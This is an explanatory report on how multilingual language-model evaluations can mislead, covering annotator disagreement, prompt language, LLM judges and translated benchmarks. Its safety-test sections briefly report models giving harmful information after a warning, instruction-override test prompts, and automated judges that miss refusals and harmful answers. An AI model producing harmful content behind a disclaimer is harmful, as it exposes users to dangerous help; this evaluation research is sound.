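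Suppose that 40% of speakers of each language would see moderate anger, a rating of 2, in a certain text and the rest would see none. At least two annotators would have to see anger for the text to count as angry, and two would be enough in all four languages, since two ratings of 2 give an average of 0.57 even among seven annotators. This is much more likely with seven annotators than with two, so the text would count as angry 16% of the time in Tatar, 35% in Swahili, 66% in Spanish and 84% in German. The labels would differ even though speakers of all four languages understood anger in the same way.

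The published reliability figures do not show how far understanding differs. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition that used these data and a few more languages. The organisers measured reliability by splitting each text's annotators into two random halves and checking how often the halves led to the same class. The results ranged from 60% to more than 90% across the datasets, which the organisers take as a sign of high quality. But this figure tends to rise with the number of annotators, as Muhammad and colleagues point out, whereas an agreement coefficient does not. A dataset with seven annotators per text can therefore look more reliable than one with three, even if individual speakers agree equally often.

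The competition's best score was 0.926 in Hindi, 0.846 in Tatar, 0.823 in English and 0.386 in Swahili. Swahili has many times more speakers than Tatar, so a lack of Swahili text to learn from is unlikely to explain its low score on its own. The texts also differed. Annotators wrote most of the Hindi sentences themselves to express an emotion on a given topic, such as family, while the Swahili texts came from news and social media, and about half of the Swahili test set was neutral.

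Mozambican Portuguese and Emakhuwa, another language of Mozambique, allow a cleaner comparison. The team translated the Portuguese texts into Emakhuwa, and the two datasets have the same reliability score, which suggests that they share one set of annotations. The best system still scored only 0.325 in Emakhuwa, against 0.548 in Portuguese. Differences between two groups of annotators can hardly explain that gap. The systems' weak Emakhuwa skills are the most likely cause, although emotion lost in translation could contribute.

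### One language, five countries

In most datasets, annotators who speak different languages also live in different places, so it is hard to separate the effect of a word from the effect of a culture. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, separated the two by using only English. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 online posts, each labelled as hate or non-hate by five annotators in each of five countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The majority in each country decided that country's label for a post.

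All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, and four agreed on another 25.5%. Australia and Britain had the highest agreement of any pair, at 83.7%, and Singapore and South Africa had the lowest, at 74.0%. Nobody had translated anything, and all annotators had read the same definition of hate speech with examples. But the examples were posts on which every country had agreed in a pilot study, so they could not show annotators how to label difficult cases.

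Some disagreements depend on local knowledge. Annotators in the United States and three other countries labelled a racist joke about Harlem as hate, but those in South Africa did not. Local knowledge can also make people more lenient. A complaint from Singapore that Malays act "holier than thou" counted as hate in Australia and Britain but not in Singapore. Lee and colleagues examined 400 disputed posts and attributed the disputes most often to sarcasm, then to annotators' personal views on a divisive topic.

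### Noise or a different boundary

Annotators from different countries may disagree about hate speech for reasons unrelated to country, since any two groups of people could disagree about it. More annotators would settle the question, because random disagreement would average out and leave any real difference in what people count as hate speech.

Suppose 40% of people in one country would call a post hateful. Two panels from that country may reach different majority verdicts by chance. If 60% of people in a second country would call the post hateful, two panels drawn from different countries should disagree more often than two from the same country. The table gives the chance of disagreement for panels of different sizes.

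| Annotators per panel | Both panels from the first country | One panel from each country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 52% |
| 5 | 43% | 57% |
| 25 | 26% | 74% |
| 101 | 4% | 96% |

With one annotator per panel, two panels from the same country disagree about as often as two panels from different countries. With 101 annotators per panel, panels from the same country nearly always agree, while panels from different countries nearly always disagree. CREHate has five annotators per country, which is too few to show a shift between countries on a single post, but a shift can show up over its 1,580 posts.

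Lee and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the differences in agreement between countries. For each post, they pooled all 25 individual labels regardless of nationality, drew two random groups of five and checked whether the groups' majority labels matched. Over 100,000 repetitions, the random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Singapore and South Africa agreed on 74.0% of posts, 8.44 standard deviations below that average. Australia and Britain were 3.22 standard deviations above it. Chance would almost never produce differences this large.

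However, much of the disagreement between countries would also appear between random groups of people. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, only about two points less than pairs of random groups. All five countries agreed on 56.2% of posts, compared with about 61% for five random groups, assuming the groups split four to one and three to two in the same proportions as the countries. The lack of consensus on the other 43.8% therefore mostly reflects how much individuals differ when panels are small, rather than cultural difference.

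Differences in annotation quality might also explain part of the low agreement between Singapore and South Africa. Annotators within each of these two countries agreed with one another less than those in the other three, with alphas of 0.34 and 0.35 against 0.41 to 0.46, and noisier labels lower a country's agreement with every other country. Singapore's annotators were also the only ones recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Tictag, so a difference between platforms could look like a difference between countries.

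For each pair of countries, Lee and colleagues also tested whether one country labelled more of the disputed posts as hate than the other. If the disagreements were random, posts that only Australia labelled as hate, for example, should be about as common as posts that only Singapore did. The two counts differed significantly in eight of the ten pairs, which suggests that in those pairs one country's annotators were more inclined to label posts as hate.

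GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched 80.6% of the American labels but only 74.7% of the Singaporean ones. When Lee and colleagues kept only posts on which all five of a country's annotators had agreed, the gap remained, at 95.3% against 87.1%. Careless annotators would seldom all make the same mistake, so the Singaporeans probably judged the posts by a different standard from the one the model had learned. Adding "in Singapore" to the question slightly lowered accuracy on the Singaporean labels, to 73.3%.

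The model gave the same answers to the same English posts in each comparison, but its score changed by six points because different people defined the correct answers. A comparison of hate speech detection in German and Hindi could show a gap of that size even if the model were equally proficient in both languages.

### The label as a word in the prompt

The way a model processes a label introduces another difference. In an older type of classifier, the labels are only numbers, and the model learns from many examples what belongs under number 2. When a researcher prompts a language model, the prompt states the question and the permitted answers in words. The model's answer can then depend on how people used the word "offensive" in its training text.

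If the prompt doesn't define the label, translating it can change the task. German dictionaries translate "offensive" as *beleidigend*, which usually means insulting to someone. A post full of obscenities aimed at nobody is offensive in English but not obviously *beleidigend*. A model that answered yes in English and no in German could be using both words correctly. If both test sets had the same gold label, it would still be marked wrong in one language.

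A definition and examples narrow what a label can mean, but its name can still influence a model's choice. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) examines this with statements from political manifestos. One prompt contained 30 category descriptions and some labelled examples. For the sentence "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit", the correct label was MARKET_REGULATION, but a Mistral model chose ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE. The most similar example had that label, and the label's name also resembles the wording of the sentence, so either could have misled the model. The researchers therefore also tested models after giving every category a different label, so that names and descriptions no longer matched. Running the same test in English and Korean could show whether a label's name has more influence in English.

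### English as a tool or as part of the test

Many researchers avoid translating labels by writing the prompt in English and inserting only the text to be classified in another language. In *The Roles of English in Evaluating Multilingual Language Models*, Poelman and de Lhoneux (2024) argue that this confuses two uses of English. It can be an *interface*, used like a programming language to get the task done, or a *natural language*, one of those in which researchers want to test a model's understanding.

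One of their examples is a news classification test in 205 languages. For Turkish, the prompt puts a Turkish sentence inside the English frame "The topic of the news ... is ...", and the answer is the English word "entertainment". People who switch between Turkish and English in conversation do not talk like this. A correct answer shows that the model can follow English instructions about Turkish text, but not that it can understand a request in Turkish.

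English prompts are also less reliable than commands in a programming language. Renaming a command doesn't change what a program does, as long as the new name is defined, but small changes in a prompt can change a model's answers. Poelman and de Lhoneux found that one set of exam questions in African languages came with English instructions that contained a grammatical error. For Amharic, the model also had to switch between two scripts. They recommend writing prompts entirely in the tested language, or mixing languages only as speakers do, even though such prompts cost more to produce.

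There is a reasonable case for keeping instructions and label definitions in English. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) did this throughout, because changing the prompt language could itself affect the scores. The models answered with a digit, so they did not have to produce a label word in any language. But they still had to read an English definition of each digit, which would help a model with good English and mediocre Macedonian.

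The right language for the instructions depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A newsroom that wants to sort Croatian articles can write its instructions in English, so it needs to know how well the model sorts them with English instructions. A score from the same prompt would be poor evidence that someone who speaks only Croatian could use the model.

### What changes when only the prompt changes

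Several experiments have measured the effect by translating the prompt while keeping the texts the same. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether posts and news reports mentioned human rights violations. Professional translators translated the instructions into languages including Russian, Chinese, Burmese and Lingala, and native speakers checked the translations. Across prompt languages, Gemini Flash 2.0 had an average F1 of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.01, while Mistral-7B averaged 0.56 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

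Nemkova and colleagues conclude that a model's stability comes from training it to follow human intentions rather than from its size, but their data cannot separate the two effects. The two least stable models were small, with seven and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both had been trained to follow instructions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones varied less, so today's leading models may well vary even less.

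A model's F1 can also stay steady while its threshold for applying a label changes, because extra correct detections can offset extra false alarms. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 standard deviation of only 0.03, yet in all six comparisons its decisions differed significantly from those it made with English instructions. Claude Sonnet 4's decisions differed significantly in five of the six. A monitoring group that switched its prompts from English to Ukrainian might therefore flag different posts even if its F1 barely changed.

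The answers in that experiment were always yes or no, so it mainly tested the language of the instructions. *How and Where to Translate?* (Gupta, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) translated the labels separately. Its five models had to match customers' requests in French or Hindi with descriptions such as "User wants to play a specific song or music". Translating only these descriptions from English into the customer's language changed accuracy by between −13.0% and +7.0% of its original value. In percentage points, the changes ranged from a loss of about 6 to a gain of about 1.

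Translating everything had larger effects. Mistral-Nemo's accuracy fell from 45% to 30% in Hindi, while accuracy for BLOOMZ, a model trained for many languages, rose from about 19% to 21% in French. These figures reflect both label meaning and the ability to copy text, because an answer counted as correct only if the model reproduced the chosen description word for word. Translating the descriptions into Hindi therefore also tested whether the model could reproduce Hindi text exactly. Letting the models answer with the description's number would have removed that difficulty.

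The prompt language seems to matter little for some tasks. *Beyond English* (Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty, 2025) varied the language of each part of the prompt separately. In one task, models decided whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and they answered in the language of the instructions. In 11 languages, the correlation between instruction language and performance ranged from −0.04 to 0.12, and none of the correlations was significant. These three labels have fairly precise logical definitions, which may leave less room for differences between languages than "hate" does. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and prompts also differed from those in the other experiments.

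The language of the prompt can greatly affect how well a model assigns hate labels. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) reports tests on the same Arabic memes with prompts in English and in Arabic. With no example in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was 0.66 in English and 0.32 in Arabic, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.76 in both. With one example, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.73 in English and 0.72 in Arabic.

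The example may have shown GPT-4o-mini only how to answer, not what the Arabic label meant. Two versions of another model, CogVLM2, scored exactly 0.0863 with the Arabic prompt and no example, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every meme or no usable answer. An example did not help every model. Llama 4 Maverick lost nine points with the Arabic prompt whether or not the prompt included one.

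Researchers also have to compare any such difference with the effect of rewording a prompt within one language. Muhammad and colleagues wrote three English versions of the question whether a text expressed a given emotion. Among the four models with results for all three versions, scores varied by 4 to 8 points. A five-point difference between one English prompt and one Hindi prompt could come from the wording. Researchers would need several prompts in each language to separate the effect of language from that of wording. Still, most models in the BRIGHTER tests did better with English prompts across many languages, a pattern that chance differences in wording would not easily produce.

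Translating the text and the instructions together makes the cause even harder to find. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared English texts under English instructions with Chinese texts under Chinese instructions, on tasks such as judging the severity of depression. This design can show that a model's judgements change, but a stricter judgement in Chinese could come from either the description of the patient or the words for "mild" and "severe". Adding English texts with Chinese instructions, and Chinese texts with English instructions, would separate the two effects.

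Sentiment labels raise the same difficulty even when no prompt is involved. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) used one automatic classifier to label language models' answers in eight languages. The classifier rated 36.48% of the English answers as negative but only 0.68% of the answers in the other seven languages. The researchers could not tell whether the English answers were more critical or the classifier, which was trained on tweets, recognised criticism mainly in English. Having native speakers label a few hundred answers in each language would be a good start towards finding out, provided they agree on what counts as negative.

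## Do graders apply the same standard in every language?

A sentiment classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but many tests ask for free text, such as a summary or advice on a tax problem. Many different answers can be good, so a dataset cannot list a single correct one. A person or another language model grades each answer, and the grader's standard takes the place of an annotation scheme. Researchers call a language model in this role a *judge*. Judges are cheap and fast, which makes them especially tempting in languages where qualified human graders are hard to find.

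### From an answer to a score

Researchers write a *rubric*, the criteria for a good answer, and put it in a prompt for the judge along with the question, the answer and a required output format. The judge replies with a verdict such as "correct" or a grade from 1 to 5, which a program extracts from the reply. If the study reports a pass rate, a threshold turns each grade into a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of answers that pass.

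Language can affect each of these steps. A rubric written with English answers in mind may describe forms of politeness or argument that are less common in other languages. The judge may misread an answer in Telugu or grade it by a lower standard. If the judge also writes its verdict in Telugu, the program may not find it.

The pass threshold can magnify a small shift in grades. Suppose a judge grades 100 answers in English and 100 equally good counterparts in Thai. It gives 30 of them a 4 in English but a 3 in Thai, and grades the rest the same in both languages. The average grade is only 0.3 lower in Thai, but if answers need a 4 to pass, the Thai pass rate is 30 percentage points lower. If they need a 3, the two pass rates are equal.

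### Correct answers in 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges reach the same verdict when only the language changes. They used five parallel datasets covering question answering, school maths, translation, summaries and dialogue in a total of 25 languages. Five judges, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, graded the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted every answer in every language.

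The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters. They treated a judge's verdicts in each language as those of a separate rater. They report an average of about 0.3, which is low. In their detailed results, the average across the 25 pairings of judge and dataset is even lower, at 0.24 for verdicts of correct or incorrect and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

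Almost every verdict should be "correct", and labels this skewed make kappa hard to interpret. On the question-answering data, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.14, while GPT-4o accepted 92.0% and had a kappa of 0.37. Given these figures, the kappa formula implies that GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time and GPT-4o about 91%, so GPT-4o's verdicts differed between languages more than twice as often despite its much higher kappa.

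The experiment included no wrong answers, so it measures how often judges reject good answers in one language and not in another, but not how often they accept bad ones. A judge that accepted every answer would be useless but perfectly consistent, so consistency alone does not show that GPT-3.5 is the better judge.

Verdicts in European languages matched the English ones best. Cohen's kappa with English ranged from 0.30 to 0.61 for Spanish and German question answering, but was 0.002 for one judge's verdicts on maths answers in Telugu. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and neither was Aya Expanse, which was trained specifically for many languages.

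With a general rubric, asking for an explanation raised GPT-4o's kappa on question answering slightly, from 0.25 to 0.32. A more detailed rubric then lowered it to 0.22, so spelling out the criteria does not guarantee that a judge will apply them evenly. On translation, none of these changes moved kappa by as much as 0.02.

Fu and Liu also had three open models vote on whether each answer was correct. The majority vote was more consistent than the least consistent model on four of the five datasets, but more consistent than the most consistent model on only two. Voting therefore mainly helps researchers who do not know which of their judges is least consistent.

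### Judges checked mainly in English

Researchers need human grades to check whether an LLM judge is right. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used such judges in several languages or in languages with few digital resources. Of these, 23 compared the judge's grades with human labels or some other reference in at least one language.

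When papers checked a model judge against human ratings in only one language, that language was often English. One team built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Another used a judge in 18 languages and treated its preferences as gold labels. Ten of the 33 papers used only OpenAI's GPT models as judges, so they had no grades from another developer's model for comparison.

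The review also describes a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 graded texts in nine languages. Where people disagreed about a text, GPT-4 tended to give the higher score, especially in languages with fewer resources or non-Latin scripts. This tendency can hide real differences in quality. A model that writes worse Bengali than English may get the same score in both if the grader misses the faults in the Bengali.

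### Refusals in ten languages

In safety tests, graders commonly decide whether an answer is harmful and whether the model refused the request. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes compared human and model graders on both decisions in a joint exercise, which it first described in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, responded to prompts about privacy, crime and intellectual property, and to attempts to override their instructions. A third model judged the answers, and human graders at the participating institutes checked its decisions.

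The judge and the human graders disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed in no more than 5%. They disagreed most often over answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information, which the judge accepted because of the warning.

These percentages should not be read as a ranking of the judge's skill in the ten languages. The Cantonese and Farsi tests left out attempts to override instructions, which caused the most disagreement in every other language except English. The models also often replied in English. One did so for more than 75% of the Telugu prompts, so much of the text graded as Telugu was in English.

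The Japanese team published its results in enough detail to show what kinds of errors the judge made. Each model answered 400 prompts.

| Japanese prompts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, according to people | 152 (38.0%) | 224 (56.0%) |
| Refusals, according to the judge | 67 (16.8%) | 150 (37.5%) |
| Unacceptable answers, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Unacceptable answers, according to the judge | 41 (10.3%) | 11 (2.8%) |

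The judge erred only by undercounting. It missed 85 of the first model's refusals and 74 of the second's, but never reported a refusal where people had found none. It also missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two thirds of the second's. Anyone who relied on the judge alone would have underestimated how often both models refused and how much harm they did.

In Farsi, the judge recognised a refusal only when it came at the start of the answer, but the models often put an explanation first. In Swahili, it missed a reply that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but overall it counted significantly more refusals than people did. Applying the same correction to every language would therefore make some of the refusal rates less accurate.

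The rubric contributed to the problem by counting only outright refusals, such as "sorry I cannot help with that". Vij and colleagues observed that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejection, which speakers might find impolite. A model that steers the user towards a legal alternative may not count as refusing, even if it gives no help with the harmful request. A lower refusal rate in Farsi could therefore reflect polite phrasing rather than weaker safeguards.

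The human grades are also an imperfect reference. Farsi and Telugu each had a single annotator. Korean had four reviewers, who disagreed considerably on several answers and sometimes changed their minds. The right answer can also depend on where the grader lives, as with labels for offence. The Cantonese annotator applied Canadian law, under which the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* has expired, so a prompt meant to test copyright protection became a legal request.

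The graders could also see the judge's verdicts while they worked, which may have led them to agree with the judge more often than they otherwise would have. The Japanese team recommends hiding the verdicts in future.

### Answers that neither refuse nor comply

A model that misunderstands a harmful request may give an irrelevant answer, which is neither a refusal nor harmful. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) gave such answers a separate label, "deflected". The benchmark covers English and seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba.

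The extra label changes the comparison with English. Across 16 models, the average share of refusals was 78.1% in English and 62.7% in six of the African languages. Harmful answers rose only from 15.8% to 17.2%, while deflected ones rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. The gap with English is 15 points if only refusals are counted and 1.4 points if only harmful answers are, and neither figure shows that the models often failed to understand the prompt.

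*TukaBench* also separates the effect of language from that of cultural setting. One part contains 100 harmful prompts from an existing English benchmark, translated without changing their Western setting. For another part, native speakers adapted the same prompts to African settings in English, and translators then translated them into each language, changing names and places where needed. Researchers can therefore compare the original and adapted prompts in English as well.

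GPT-4o refused 95% of the original prompts in English and 74% of the adapted ones, a drop of 21 points. Its average refusal rate in the seven African languages fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 54%. The adapted prompts contain more specific detail than the originals, so they are not equivalent requests in a new setting. Comparing only the English originals with the adapted African-language prompts would have shown a gap of 41 points, about half of which also appears between the two sets of English prompts.

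All these rates are based on labels from one judge, GPT-4.1. To check its labels, Akinode and colleagues compared them, and those of two newer judges, with labels from native speakers of six languages. Three speakers of each language labelled the same 250 answers in their language, 1,500 in total, and the majority label became the reference.

| Language | Deflected, according to people | GPT-4.1 agreement | Gemini 3.5 agreement | Opus 5 agreement |
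|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 9.2% | 79.8% | 75.3% | 72.0% |
| Hausa | 9.6% | 69.5% | 75.7% | 73.6% |
| Chichewa | 22.0% | 66.1% | 71.2% | 67.6% |
| Yoruba | 38.8% | 60.6% | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Igbo | 51.2% | 57.8% | 64.7% | 67.1% |
| Amharic | 63.2% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 60.1% |

With about 250 answers per language, each agreement figure has a margin of error of roughly six points. The newer judges differed less between languages than GPT-4.1 did, mainly because they agreed more with people in the languages where GPT-4.1 was weakest. In Swahili, both agreed with people less than GPT-4.1 did.

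Akinode and colleagues attribute the low figures to scarce resources and, for Amharic, to its script. Another possible explanation is that judges find it hard, in any language, to tell a deflected answer from a refusal or a harmful one. In the table, the higher a language's share of deflected answers, the lower GPT-4.1's agreement with people, without exception, and the other two judges come close to the same pattern. The two explanations could be connected, since the judge probably has trouble understanding the same languages as the tested models. Breaking down the judges' errors by label within each language, as the Japanese team did, would help to separate the two explanations.

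### Correcting a refusal rate

A judge's errors need not spoil a comparison if researchers can measure them. Suppose a model truly refuses 90% of harmful prompts in each of two languages. The judge misses 2% of the refusals in language A and 12% in language B, and makes no other errors. The measured rates are then

language A: 0.90 × 0.98 = 88.2%

language B: 0.90 × 0.88 = 79.2%

The model appears to refuse nine points less often in language B, although its behaviour is the same in both.

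To correct the rates, researchers have people grade a random sample of answers in each language and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample yields two figures. *Sensitivity* is the share of true refusals that the judge labels as refusals, and *specificity* is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, put these into a formula from 1978 that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests:

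true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, specificity is 1, so the formula divides the measured rate by the sensitivity. If the sensitivity estimated from the samples is 0.98 in language A and 0.88 in language B, the corrected rates are 88.2%/0.98 and 79.2%/0.88, both 90%. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the formula is the same as the earlier one for wrong gold labels.

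Each language needs its own sample of hand-graded answers. If the researchers graded answers by hand only in language A and used the sensitivity measured there for both languages, the corrected rate for language B would be 80.8% and the false gap would be 9.2 points, slightly wider than before the correction.

The samples also have to be large enough. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 answers in each language and people grade another 200. By the usual approximation, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 3 points in language A and 6 in language B. The 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 4 points. In language B, the researchers would therefore do better to report only the human grades, even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues work out more generally when a judge improves on human grades alone.

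A sample in the right language can still mislead if it comes from a different model. In the Japanese test, the judge caught 44% of the first model's refusals but 67% of the second's. The judge put the second model's refusal rate at 37.5%. Correcting that rate with the judge's 44% sensitivity to the first model's refusals would give about 85%, but people had counted 56%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that sharing a sample in this way can reverse a comparison between two models. This happened with biology questions from an academic benchmark, where the corrected figures ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. For one of the judges, it was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09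 on the other's. Fiedler did not compare languages, but the same arithmetic applies whenever a judge's error rates differ between groups of answers.

A test of two models in ten languages could therefore need 20 human-graded samples, or 4,000 answers if each sample has 200. In Fiedler's simulations, a method called PPI++ performed better than the 1978 formula when the judge was weak. PPI++ starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to refine them, but it too generally needs a sample for each model.

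These corrections only bring the judge's figures into line with the human graders'. If Farsi graders accept a polite change of subject as a refusal and English graders require "I can't", the corrected rates will still differ for a model that behaves identically in both languages. Having bilingual graders label some answers in both languages would help reveal such a difference before anyone collects the larger samples.

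## Does translating one test keep its answers right?

Translating a test gives every language the same questions and reuses the gold labels without relabeling, which seems to avoid most of these problems. But it assumes that the label for each English item is also correct for its translation.

In *XNLI*, Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018) relied on this assumption for *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. These three labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. Workers wrote 7,500 English pairs, professionals translated them into 14 other languages, and the researchers copied the English labels to the translations. They preferred this to collecting new pairs in each language partly because speakers of different languages might interpret the writing instructions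 differently.

### Rechecking copied labels

Conneau and colleagues found one Chinese pair whose label was wrong after translation. The English hypothesis used "upright" for someone who was standing, but the Chinese translation said "sitting upright", which turned an entailment into a contradiction. Such cases were hard to find, which they took as a sign that few existed. Two bilingual annotators also relabelled 100 examples each in English and French, and reproduced the original label for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones.

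With so few examples, the margin of error on that two-point difference is at least seven points. French is also an easy case, and later checks on other languages found larger gaps. In *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), annotators reproduced 71.25% of the labels in English and 63.25% in Burmese. In *AmericasNLI* (2021), the figures for 450 pairs were 81.78% in English, 76.44% in Bribri, an indigenous language of Costa Rica, and 71.56% in Spanish. The low Spanish figure suggests that such checks also reflect differences in how people read each language.

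The gap between two such figures understates how many labels changed. Suppose annotators choose the right label with probability r in both languages, and their errors fall evenly on the two wrong labels. Where translation has changed the right label, they will still match the old one by mistake (1 − r)/2 of the time. If translation changes a share q of the labels, then

gap = q × (3r − 1)/2

By this formula, translation changed about 14% of the Burmese labels, 7% of the Bribri and 3% of the French. If annotators found the Burmese text harder to judge, the true share for Burmese is lower.

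A correct translation can also change a label. *KorNLI and KorSTS* (2020), which describes a Korean dataset made in the same way, mentions the case of an English noun that specifies gender when its Korean equivalent does not. The Korean word *joka*, for example, means either nephew or niece. "My nephew is ill" entails that a male relative is ill, but its Korean translation does not. The paper acknowledges that some copied labels may no longer be correct. It adds that analysing these errors systematically would take as much human effort as labelling a new dataset, in which case translation would no longer save work.

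### Shared words as a shortcut

Translation can change a model's score even when every label stays right. The XNLI translators worked on premises and hypotheses separately to avoid adding context from one to the other, so they might translate the same English word differently in the two sentences. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, showed that this affected scores because models of the time used shared words as a shortcut, choosing "entailment" more readily when the two sentences had more words in common.

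In every language, exactly a third of the XNLI pairs are entailments. XLM-R, trained on English pairs, labelled 32.4% of the English test pairs as entailments but only 27.0% of the pairs in other languages. Artetxe and colleagues made the training data resemble translated text by machine-translating the English sentences into Finnish and back. After training on this version, XLM-R labelled 33.1% of the pairs in other languages as entailments. Its accuracy in those languages rose from about 80% to 83%, while its English accuracy fell by one point. The accuracy gap between English and the other languages shrank from 10 points to about 7, without any labelled training examples in a new language.

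The team also reversed the direction of translation. Native speakers wrote 2,490 new pairs in Spanish, and professionals translated them into English. XLM-R, still trained on original English, scored 81.0% on the Spanish pairs and 77.5% on the English translations. A researcher with only these two scores might conclude that the model understood Spanish better than English.

*Translationese* is linguists' term for the features, such as simplified wording, that distinguish a translation from text originally written in the same language. Artetxe and colleagues treat the loss of shared words as a separate problem, because that loss comes from translating sentences without their context. The effect was less clear in question-answering tests whose translators had seen each question together with its passage. Artetxe and colleagues therefore recommended translating whole documents, writing original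 items in every language, or starting from a language other than English. They also noted that the fault could lie with the English test, because its shared words gave answers away. On that view, translation improved the test, and the English score was inflated.

Rajaee and Monz (2024), in *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models*, removed most of the words shared by premise and hypothesis by putting the two in different languages. The accuracy of mBERT, an early multilingual model, fell from 61.3% to 22.3% on entailments but rose slightly on the other pairs. The loss of shared words may not explain the whole drop, because the model may also have struggled to connect two languages. A version trained on English sentences with shuffled words still scored 63.8% on same-language pairs, compared with 65.7% after normal training, so much of the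 original score required little grammar.

### Do newer models use traces of English?

These older models learned the task from hundreds of thousands of English pairs, which gave them many chances to pick up shortcuts. Current models usually answer from a prompt alone. In *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, Lin, Liu and Li (2026) looked for similar effects in newer models on Chinese translations of English exam questions. Traces of English might raise a model's score and distorted meaning would lower it, but a test score shows only the combined effect.

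To separate the two, Lin and colleagues had the Chinese model DeepSeek rewrite 119 translated questions in more natural Chinese without changing their content or answers. Scores should have fallen if traces of English had been helping, but across five models they rose by an average of 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.1). This gives no sign that English wording inflates scores, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

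Lin and colleagues put more weight on a contrast between two groups of questions. Rewriting raised scores by 10.3 points on questions they had classed as carrying many traces of English, and lowered them by 1.5 points on questions with few. However, they had classed the questions by models' earlier answers, not by their wording. A question went into the first group if three models had all answered it correctly in English but at least one had failed in Chinese, and into the second if all three had answered correctly in both languages. Those three models, which also supplied most of the new answers, had room to improve on the first group but could only do worse on the second. Some of the contrast would therefore appear even if rewriting only gave the models another try. Asking them the original Chinese questions a second time would show how much of the contrast arises this way.

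The rewriting also introduced errors. People checked 50 rewrites and found one that had left out a list of statements the question referred to, so the question couldn't be answered.

### What audits of current tests found

Ordinary translation errors are easier to demonstrate. EU20 is a suite of five English tests translated into 20 European languages with DeepL. Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) found in *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* that the answer key always pointed to the same option as in English. But a correct key doesn't help if that option is blank, and in HellaSwag, which asks for the best ending to a short description, 327 of 10,042 questions had empty answer options in at least one language.

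The researchers then asked three language models to mark errors in the translations. They counted an item as clean if at least two of the models found no error.

| Test | Content | Clean items |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science questions | 72.6% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 66.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 65.2% |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 56.7% |
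| HellaSwag | Endings for short descriptions | 19.3% |

These percentages are rough. In a follow-up, Thellmann and colleagues had professional translators mark translation errors in 225 EU20 items across nine languages. The three kinds of model used in the first audit located these errors poorly, with F1 scores of 0.13 to 0.23 against the translators' marks, while GPT-5.2 reached 0.55. These scores may understate how well the models identify faulty items, because a model can mark the wrong words in an item that really is faulty. A separate automatic measure of translation quality also ranked ARC first and HellaSwag last, so those two positions are probably right.

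Some of the errors changed what a question asked. In a French item about morality, "wrong" became *faux*, which means factually false. A Danish science question asked about stopping time instead of stopping distance. A Slovenian maths problem replaced feet with metres, which made the calculation invalid. In each case, a model had answered the English original correctly but got the translation wrong.

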